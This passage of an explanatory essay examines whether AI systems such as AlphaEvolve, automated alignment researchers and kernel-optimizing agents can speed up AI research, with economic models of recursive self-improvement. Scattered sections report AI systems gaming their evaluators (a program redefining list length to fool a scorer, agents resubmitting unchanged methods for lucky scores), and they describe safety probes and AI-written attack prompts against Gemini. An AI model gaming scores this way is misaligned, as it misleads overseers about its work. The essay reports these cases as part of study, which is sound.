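Even so, Davis called the range of problems "remarkably narrow", and he objected to a headline in *Nature* that described AlphaEvolve as general-purpose. The article, reprinted in Scientific American as *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, quotes Simon Frieder, a mathematician and AI researcher at Oxford, who expected people to apply AlphaEvolve only to the "narrow slice" of tasks that they can present as problems to be solved through code. In the same article, the physicist Mario Krenn praised the system and suggested using it anywhere in science that has concrete metrics or simulations. Frieder and Krenn agree that AlphaEvolve needs problems whose solutions a computer can evaluate, but they differ on how much of science meets that requirement.

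Davis also wanted to know what resources the successes had required. Google DeepMind had tried more than 50 mathematical problems but had published only the 13 on which AlphaEvolve beat the best known solution. It had not reported how many hours people spent on each problem, how many attempts they made with different settings, or how much computing power they used. The human effort matters for AI research too, because if an expert has to work for weeks to turn a question into something AlphaEvolve can search, the expert is still doing much of the research.

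### The 48-multiplication result

The AlphaEvolve discovery that got the most attention was a new way to multiply two 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The textbook method takes 64. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. His method also works on 4×4 matrices if each is treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks. Using it at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, one more than AlphaEvolve's method.

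Saving one multiplication matters more for large matrices, because one can cut them into a 4×4 grid of blocks, then cut each block the same way, repeatedly. Every level of cutting saves another 1/49, or about 2%. For matrices with n rows and columns, the number of multiplications grows roughly as n^2.807 (log 49 / log 4) with Strassen's method and n^2.792 (log 48 / log 4) with AlphaEvolve's. Theorists already know methods with an exponent of about 2.37, as Davis pointed out, but these are far too cumbersome to use.

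Davis's main doubt was that AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so he calculated that the method needs somewhere between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices, which would be more than the 49 in Strassen's method.

Later work has largely removed this doubt by showing that 48 multiplications are enough for real matrices too. Within the same month, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presented a method that doesn't need complex numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presented a more accurate one that uses only fractions.

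The practical value is still unclear, and the result did not make Gemini cheaper to train, since the Gemini kernel was a separate project.

### What the search contributes and what people contribute

Mathematicians have since used AlphaEvolve on many more problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, whose authors include Terence Tao, covers 67 of them in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, according to the summary in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). But Tao and his co-authors warn that AlphaEvolve is "not a general-purpose solver" and mainly suits problems where the aim is to construct an object with good numerical properties, which still fall within Frieder's slice.

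*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* partly answers the question about human effort. Google DeepMind gave 11 outside mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months. They ran more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each, and published several papers on what they found. Getting started was easy because an AI assistant wrote the first version of the code, but it was harder to get AlphaEvolve to search for the right thing. For example, one program "created a new class type list" and changed what its length meant, which fooled the evaluator.

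In another case, a mathematician wanted to do a geometric task with as few flat cuts as possible. AlphaEvolve made no progress because the score didn't distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. The mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving credit for partial solutions, but the mathematician warned that a 99% solution can look very different from a complete one. Deciding what deserved partial credit required mathematical judgment from the people involved.

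Two studies of similar systems suggest that this kind of framing matters more than the search method. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that much simpler systems matched or outperformed elaborate evolutionary ones. For mathematical bounds, the choice of what to search mattered far more than how the search was done.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four such systems, not including AlphaEvolve. The most common edit was tuning, or changing a program's numerical settings. In the typical run, about 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines the search had already deleted. The researchers then took programs from partway through the mathematical runs and tuned only their settings, using a standard method and 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat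 the best program from the entire run.

So a rising score can come largely from tuning. But the search had to produce those halfway programs first, and Pelleriti and colleagues found that changes to a program's structure, though much rarer than tuning, were more likely than most edits to raise the score.

### Beyond AlphaEvolve's method

Newer systems have solved a different kind of mathematical problem. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 5.6 Pro models resolved many of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's Astra model produced ten results on longstanding problems, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and a proof that non-sofic groups (groups that finite permutations cannot approximate) exist.

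These results go well beyond the narrow range that Davis described. Showing that a certain kind of group exists usually takes a proof, and a half-finished proof has no score that a search could improve. But mathematics is unusual in that experts, and sometimes computers, can check a finished proof step by step. People had also decided beforehand that these problems were worth solving. A researcher who wonders why a model behaves strangely may not have a well-posed question or a way to be sure of the answer.

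### How much of AI research has a score?

Defenders can reply that even if Frieder's slice is a small part of most sciences, it is a large part of machine learning. A researcher who wants to improve a training method changes some code, trains a model and checks a score, such as how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several projects of this type. In one, the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten the human baseline in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

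Some skeptics had anticipated this reply in online discussions of AlphaEvolve. They argued that AlphaEvolve turns computing power into better scores rather than doing conceptual research, so its success has almost no bearing on whether language models can innovate elsewhere. They granted that AI development involves a lot of code that can be scored, which could allow some self-improvement. But they argued that if language models can make discoveries only where there is a score, no realistic amount of self-improvement will lead to an intelligence explosion.

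This argument depends on the improved models having the same limits as the old ones, and they might not. A laboratory that can train models more cheaply can train larger ones, and larger models have often gained abilities that nobody optimized for directly. A laboratory could also speed up a great deal without an intelligence explosion. Still, the skeptics are right that a better score on one task doesn't establish a general ability to come up with ideas.

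### Google's probes

Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve for AI safety research as well as engineering. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used probes to detect users who ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks, because having a second language model read every request is expensive. A probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a request is harmful from the numbers Gemini computes internally while processing it.

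One existing type of probe, the attention probe, takes a weighted average over the whole request, which can dilute a short harmful passage in a very long request. It missed 88% of the attacks in such requests. AlphaEvolve started from this type and generated about 2,500 designs, which the evaluator scored by their errors. The search closed about half the gap in test error between the attention probe and the best possible performance. The final design missed fewer than 5% of the attacks in long requests.

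Part of AlphaEvolve's solution was to judge a request by its most suspicious points instead of an average. The researchers had developed a similar idea themselves, and their preferred probe performed about as well as AlphaEvolve's. AlphaEvolve did more than tune the probe, since it arrived at a design idea that experts also considered worth trying.

But Kramár and colleagues had trouble with the evaluator. The same design gets different scores depending on the random numbers used to start its training, and they think a large early gain was mostly luck. The final designs also improved less on the test data than their search scores had suggested. In a related project, AlphaEvolve wrote attack requests to test Gemini's defenses, and some were so long that they crashed the servers. The evaluator counted the missing responses as successful attacks until the researchers fixed the evaluator.

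Late in the run, the best programs also contained strange comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the prompts had asked the model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

Kramár and colleagues recommend systems like AlphaEvolve for safety problems that researchers can express as one or more numbers to optimize. AlphaEvolve saved them from designing probes by hand, but they warn of a "large overhead" because they had to alternate between running it and repairing the setup around it.

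### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Agents took over more of the research in a project by Anthropic and academic collaborators. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten known failures in small language models. The failures included deception, claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs).

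Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and described each one in a short paper before seeing any results. They then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. Cheating was difficult because a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero, and it was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

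For all ten failures, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. The result therefore depended on people first building several good tests of the same failure.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison. The people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, which suggests that they didn't need help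 choosing a direction once people had defined the problem.

They weren't especially original, however. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published approach. Chen and colleagues also flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, much as Mythos Preview had done with its timing measurements.

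In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version. This is close to the closed loop that would matter most, in which one model helps train a better one. But the audit covers only the ten failures, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing the audit score. The released model also went through Anthropic's own alignment training, so the experiment shows what such a loop could do, but not that Anthropic relies on one.

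Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why automating such research could be dangerous as well as slow. If neither people nor AI can reliably spot errors, automated research could convince a laboratory that an unsafe model is safe.

### A test without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended research. They gave an agent the main question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, reviewed what the agent wrote.

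One question was whether researchers can break a language model's "personality" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to detect, without knowing the correct answers, that a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to rented chips.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although people had to patch a bug in the software that ran the agents. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and most respondents had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

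Even so, the original authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas, but the agents abandoned these hypotheses after small, unconvincing experiments. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the internal workings of such models did not help in detecting the problem. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the original authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

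Two papers are a very small sample, since an agent that succeeded half the time would fail both times in a quarter of such tests. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents also had days rather than months, and had no option to conclude that they had nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced how they designed the test and interpreted the logs.

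The logs are therefore more informative than the two scores. The agents made the same mistakes in both projects, and most of these recurred when the team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent found a more realistic dataset, but it used up its budget in just over two days. More time alone probably would not have helped the original agents, because they left much of their budget unused.

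### How far the objection still holds

The agents in the main experiments of both Chen and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues ran on Opus 4.8, so a weaker model doesn't explain the difference in results. Several differences between the tests could explain it. Most obviously, only one group of agents had a score to improve. That group also had many attempts at each problem, and its task of beating ideas that people couldn't revise was easier than writing a paper for a top conference.

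AI systems can now read the literature, invent training methods and prove theorems, so the 2025 objection that they can only optimize things like kernels and packing problems is no longer fair. In the strongest examples, however, people still chose the problem and had a reliable way to check the answer. This narrower objection still counts against claims that AI can take over research as a whole.

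How much gains on automatically scored problems speed up AI research depends on how much of that research has a usable score. By the reasoning of Amdahl's law, if a share p of the work has one and AI makes that share instantaneous, research becomes at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. The limit is 2 times if p is 50% and 10 times if p is 90%. Nobody has a good estimate of p. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended.

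The share of AI research that can be scored automatically could also grow. Researchers can build benchmarks for problems that lack them, as they did for deception and sycophancy, and AI reviewers might eventually evaluate whole papers. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, in agreement with the original authors. But both papers were poor, so it is unclear whether that reviewer would have recognized a good one. Another AI reviewing tool had recommended accepting early drafts.

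Neither study tested Astra or Gemini 4. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. A clear acceptance from the original authors would be much stronger evidence against the objection than another benchmark record.

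## Do successive gains shrink or grow?

Skeptics also argue that savings like AlphaEvolve's will run out. A program contains a limited amount of waste, and whoever optimizes it tends to remove the most obvious waste first, so later savings are smaller or take more work to find. If AI development as a whole works like this, the 1% that Google took off Gemini's training time was one of the easy gains, and a self-improvement loop that starts with it will slow down.

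For a single program, experiments so far mostly support the objection that successive gains shrink. Whether they shrink across AI development as a whole is much less certain, because new models and methods keep giving developers new things to optimize. Researchers have tried to measure which effect is stronger, but their estimates range from slowing progress to accelerating progress.

### Ten rounds that start with 1%

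Suppose an AI system makes AI training 1% more efficient, and its developers then use that system, or a model trained with the saved compute, to look for the next gain. The total gain after ten rounds depends almost entirely on how large each gain is relative to the one before.

| Each gain, compared with the last | Tenth gain | Total after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.002% | 2.0% |
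| The same size | 1% | 10.5% |
| 1.01 times as large | 1.09% | 11.0% |
| 1.5 times as large | 38% | 178% (2.8 times the original efficiency) |

A single 1% saving is consistent with every row. If later gains keep halving, even a thousand more rounds won't push the total much past 2%. If they stay the same size, the total keeps growing but never speeds up. Only the last row, where each gain is 50% larger than the one before, looks like the start of an explosion, and it would be hard to recognize at first. After three rounds, the totals are 1.8% for halving gains, 3.0% for equal gains and 4.8% for growing gains.

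The row with a ratio of 1.01 shows what happens if the only improvement is that the model needs less computing power. A 1% reduction frees about 1% of the computing power. If the developers put all of it into a longer search, and the search finds 1% more as a result, the next gain is 1.01% instead of 1%. At that ratio, the gains take about 70 rounds to double, which is more than 17 years if each round takes three months. This estimate is generous, because a search usually finds less and less the longer it runs.

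For the gains to grow by half each time, the model has to get better at finding optimizations. It would have to find a 1.5% saving with the same computing power that found 1% before, and using a 1% saving for more training would improve its ability to do that very little. Later Claude models became far better at Anthropic's training-code task, but they also benefited from more chips, better data and a larger staff.

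### How a spurt ends

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than with others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts".

Some improvements have low ceilings. A kernel that already runs at 50% of the chip's potential can't become more than twice as fast on that chip. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve a lot.

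The other reason is essentially Amdahl's law, applied over several rounds. Suppose training uses 100 units of compute, split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If it halves the compute that process needs in every round, the total falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5 and 56.25. The AI does equally well each time, but the overall saving shrinks from 25% to 17% to 10%, and the total never falls below 50. The Gemini kernel took up only about 5% of the run, so improving it could save at most about 5%. To sustain rapid gains, AI would have to start improving the other process too.

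*The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes self-improvement as an S-curve. At the start, AI systems are too weak to help much, and at the end, further improvements are very hard to find. In between, each improvement saves more effort than it took to find. If this is right, gains could speed up later even if they are slow today, and any period of fast gains could end.

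### The standard model

Economists have a simple model for this contest between better tools and harder problems, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI. Let A be efficiency, meaning how much AI developers get out of a given amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

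The growth rate is the percentage by which A rises each year, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall speed. The two exponents are the important symbols.

λ (lambda) measures how much additional effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as much effort makes progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they don't get harder at all. If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort can produce.

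As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire and equip them. If AI does all of it, R can rise in proportion to A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with A in the formula gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

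For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, a doubling of efficiency has two effects on the growth rate. The additional research effort multiplies it by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. Growth therefore becomes 15% faster. If the two values are swapped, it becomes 13% slower.

Researchers usually combine the exponents into one number, r = λ/β, which is the model's measure of the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. Growth accelerates if r is above 1.

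The table row with a ratio of 1.01 is close to this model with λ = 1 and β = 0. It easily meets the condition for acceleration, but little changes for dozens of rounds, so growth can meet the condition long before anyone would notice it speeding up.

### What Forethought and Epoch AI estimate

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. They call it a "software intelligence explosion" if progress then keeps getting faster.

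Eth and Davidson suppose that software takes one month to double in capacity when AI first takes over the research. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a bit under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall as software approaches the physical limits of the chips it runs on. They see no reason to expect those limits to lie just above the level of human researchers.

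Even if skeptics are right that returns diminish, progress could still be very fast for a year, provided that AI can do all of the research.

Estimating r requires data on how fast some kind of software has improved and how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Epoch AI's best data are for Stockfish, a free chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each change adds to its playing strength, and Epoch AI converted these gains into the additional computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so r is probably below 1 but could be above it.

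For four other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and it measured effort by counting the people who published relevant papers. Eth and Davidson list the central estimates, which are all above 1.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
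| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

These estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90% range for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4, and none of the four fields has an estimate significantly above 1. Some of the estimates also measure the wrong quantity. The vision data tracks the compute needed to train a system, whereas the model depends on the compute needed to run a finished AI researcher. Software does seem to have unusually high returns, since economists have estimated an r of about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole.

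Epoch AI and Forethought's Eth and Davidson draw different conclusions from largely the same numbers. Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess, because the data is best there, and doesn't think the evidence for a software-only explosion is strong. Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision, because it is closest to modern AI. They also argue that the estimates leave out techniques applied after the main training run and new capabilities that don't show up as efficiency, each of which could raise r by a factor of up to 2. Their best guess for r is 1 to 4.

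The case for vision over chess seems reasonable, but the two adjustments are guesses, and much of the estimate of 4 depends on them. Eth and Davidson also lower their range to between 0.5 and 2 to account for the fixed number of chips. That range runs from a factor of two below the threshold of 1 to a factor of two above it, so it is not much of a prediction either way.

Even if r is above 1, the size of an explosion also depends on other factors. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combines r with the initial speedup from automating research and the distance to the limits of software. A high r matters less if software is already close to those limits.

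### Whether research can speed up without more chips

The reason for lowering the range is that AI researchers need chips to run experiments. In all the historical data, computing power grew along with research effort. If the additional chips produced much of the progress, multiplying the number of AI researchers without adding chips would achieve much less than the estimates imply.

Experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on the final training runs of its models, and the other 90% on experiments and other runs that didn't go directly into a product. But the important question is whether more thinking can replace some of those experiments. Two of those colleagues, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had earlier tried to measure this from how laboratories responded to changes in the relative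 price of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson think that AI researchers would find ways around the shortage. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. With abundant AI labor, a laboratory could plan every experiment more carefully, catch bugs before starting and stop a run as soon as the result was clear.

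These are good reasons to expect some progress with fixed chips, but some ideas help only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that much of the measured progress came from such ideas. A laboratory that stopped adding chips would eventually use up the ideas that work at its current scale, and it would not benefit from discoveries that only help larger runs. Eth and Davidson similarly worry that researchers have been picking the easy ideas at each new scale. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found mostly large-scale ideas because they knew larger runs were coming. With fixed chips, they would have had a reason to look for ideas that work at their current scale.

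Time may limit progress as much as computing power does. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the usual case for an explosion is incomplete because it accounts for how fast research effort grows, but not for how fast people get better at using more research effort in parallel. If an experiment takes a month and the next one depends on its result, a million AI researchers can't finish both in a week.

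The longest wait of this kind is for the training run. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, the developer could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. That seems right in principle, but it depends on efficiency gains far larger than 1%.

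### A calibration for 2026

The estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, an economist at the AI measurement organization METR, and his colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration today, when AI does only part of the research. They define this as an acceleration that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

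They break the loop into three steps: research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms improve models, and better models add to research effort. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the strengths of the three steps, and progress accelerates if it is above 1.

For the first step, they take the returns to research as 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. Their figures imply that doubling either a model's training compute or the efficiency of its algorithms adds about 4.5 points.

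With returns of 1, a laboratory that has just doubled its algorithmic efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep improving it at the same rate. The doubling has also given it a model that is 4.5 points better. Progress speeds up if that model makes the laboratory's research at least twice as productive, which is a gain of about 15% per point.

There is almost no direct evidence on the third step, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic's staff are now 4 times as productive, as they reported in the survey about Mythos Preview, productivity rose by about 9% per point. A model that is 4.5 points better would then raise research effort by a little under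 50%, but the condition requires 100%.

They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening. Replacing the fourfold figure with Anthropic's lower estimate for its overall progress (less than a factor of two) gives a gain of at most about 4% per point.

By the same numbers, the Gemini kernel's roughly 1% increase in effective computing power for training would raise a model's score by about 0.07 points. At 9% per point, that would add around 0.6% to research effort. The laboratory would need 1% more effort just to keep its pace, so each gain would be very slightly smaller than the last instead of compounding. Over ten rounds, the total would be a little below the 10.5% in the table's row of equal gains, but well above what halving gains would produce.

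This conclusion depends on uncertain growth rates, however. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year, Ho's best guess in 2026, while research effort still triples, the returns to research are about 2.1. The threshold then drops from 15% per point to around 7%, which is below the estimate of 9%. But research effort has probably been more than tripling each year lately, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the laboratories has the data to settle this, and Cunningham and his co-authors ask companies to publish more of it, including how they split research spending between staff and computing power.

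The 9% is also an average over a year and a half in which the models changed a great deal. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, for example, the most recent gains would be worth about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is probably rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

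The calibration in their paper leaves out the loop through revenue, which Altman also mentioned, because it is slower. Including it would make acceleration easier to reach. But they also say the acceleration could be confined to narrow abilities such as optimizing code, where results are easy to check. AI systems would then get faster and faster at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at most of what people want from them.

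### What happens in repeated rounds

A more direct way to study compounding is to have an AI system optimize something repeatedly and check whether later attempts do better because of earlier ones. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes an Amazon system that did this for 235 kernel problems from a public Nvidia benchmark, running more than a thousand agents at once, all on Claude Opus 5.5. For each problem, the system kept an archive of every correct kernel. A controller agent chose one to build on and told another agent what to try. By November 11, 2026, the kernels ranked first on all three public leaderboards the team had entered and averaged 4.4 times the speed of the benchmark's baseline.

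Most of the improvement came early. In each group of problems, 73% to 85% of the total rise in score came in the first 15% of the running time. Measured by attempts, the gains shrank even faster, with 81% coming from the first 2% of the kernels the system tested.

The scoring exaggerates the drop somewhat, because equal speedups earn less and less as a kernel improves. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the chip's theoretical speed limit. If that limit is ten times the baseline's speed, halving a kernel's running time three times in a row adds 0.19, then 0.16, then 0.12. Later in the run, the team also moved agents to problems where it was close behind the leader, which weren't necessarily the ones with the most room for improvement. But these effects probably explain only part of such a steep drop, and the result is what the diminishing-returns objection predicts.

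Qu and colleagues chose the name CompoundingKernel because later kernels build on earlier ones, and in some cases this clearly mattered. On one problem, the controller asked for a completely different way of computing attention when the best kernel was 9.71 times as fast as the baseline. The first version ran at only 1.52 times the baseline's speed, so a search that kept only its current best would have discarded it. Another agent found out why it was slow and got it to 7.10. A third combined the new attention code with the best kernel at the time, which had reached 12.93, and the result ran at 13.97. The search eventually reached 27.36, and 93% of the kernels it produced for this problem descend from that first version.

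However, the best kernel that does not descend from the slow one reached 24.87, so the detour may have added only about 10%. That comparison is uncertain because agents could copy code from any kernel in the archive, but the records show only which kernel each agent started from.

A comparison of two ways to run the search suggests that better results came from more attempts. The researchers gave the controller and a simpler, hand-coded selection rule 24 hours each on the same problems. The controller got better results on 35 of 38, but it had also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. After equal numbers of attempts, it was ahead on only 15 problems and behind on 23, so its choices were no better than the simple rule's. Both methods could build on earlier kernels, so the comparison doesn't show whether doing so helps. Testing that would require giving one group of agents the archive and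 another group the same number of attempts without it, which none of the researchers' three controlled comparisons did.

The system did improve its own search in one respect. Early on, agents waited in line for chips that were busy only about 13% of the time, because each agent reserved a chip while still preparing its code. A set of fixes raised the number of kernels tested per hour by a factor of 3.6, although other changes in the same period may have contributed. AI agents worked on such fixes, and people approved them. This gain is also limited, because with chips busy 13% of the time, better scheduling could raise the rate at most about eightfold unless the tests themselves became shorter.

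The optimizations also didn't feed back into Claude Opus 5.5, which stayed the same throughout. The team has yet to try its kernels in software that runs language models, and it expects a smaller gain there because such software already uses well-tuned kernels.

Smaller experiments show a similar pattern. In the 121 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, progress was typically "jackpot-then-flat", with a few large jumps and long stretches without improvement. Each run had 100 rounds, but the typical winning program was only six steps from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. Most of the effort went into branches that didn't lead to the winning program. Some of the gains also weren't real. On one contest problem, a program that had improved on the public tests did much worse on the hidden ones.

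In *EvoMem*, Volkov, Khrulkov and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether earlier work helps later work. Systems like AlphaEvolve usually start each new problem without anything they learned on previous ones. EvoMem goes through finished runs, extracts the ideas that led to improvements, and puts up to three of them in the prompt when the model edits a program for a different problem. The comparison runs use the same model and search without these ideas, so a better model can't explain any difference. In most settings they tried, adding the ideas improved the average result or made the search faster, though the benefit varied from task to task.

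This is decent evidence that a later round can do better because of an earlier one. But it covers only one step, from one set of runs to the next. For gains to compound, the second set would have to produce better advice than the first, and the third better advice than the second.

A new AI model may matter more than any of this. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. A version posted to a forum, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, roughly estimates that, as of March 2026, agents could advance an optimization problem by about as much as a professional could in a month, and then stalled. Adding more agents of the same kind helped much less than adding more people. To get further, developers needed a stronger model or better software around it.

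In this picture, progress jumps with each new generation of models, then plateaus. This fits fairly well with Google's work on compiler rules, in which Gemini 3 Pro improved on the best rule that Gemini 2.5 Pro had found. Such jumps would compound only if the savings found by one generation made the next one arrive sooner or become more capable.

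## How have forecasters answered, and does measured progress show an acceleration?

Forecasters disagree sharply about how soon AI could take over AI research, and most of their evidence is newer than AlphaEvolve. In November 2026, outside researchers reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Several well-known forecasters then moved their predicted dates years earlier. Skeptics reply that progress across the field has sped up much less, and that AI agents still often fail at everyday research tasks.

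### AlphaEvolve and the existing trend

When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, an online commenter pointed out that Google had already been using the system's discoveries for months. Google was therefore further along with self-improvement than outsiders had known. But any effect of those discoveries on the pace of AI progress was already part of the trend that forecasters were extrapolating, so the announcement gave them no reason to expect the trend to steepen.

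This argument holds for the discoveries Google had already deployed, although the kernel added only a few days of progress, so the trend would have looked the same without it. The argument is weaker for later discoveries. If each gain makes the next one larger, past data contain only the small early gains, and extending the trend will underestimate future progress. The result also surprised the commenter, who became less confident in dismissing very early dates for advanced AI.

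The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, later changed its dates for other reasons. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI first automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%.

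In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* predicted when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons they listed were a new version of a coding test, results from newer models, faster growth in those results, and how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo; AlphaEvolve was not among them.

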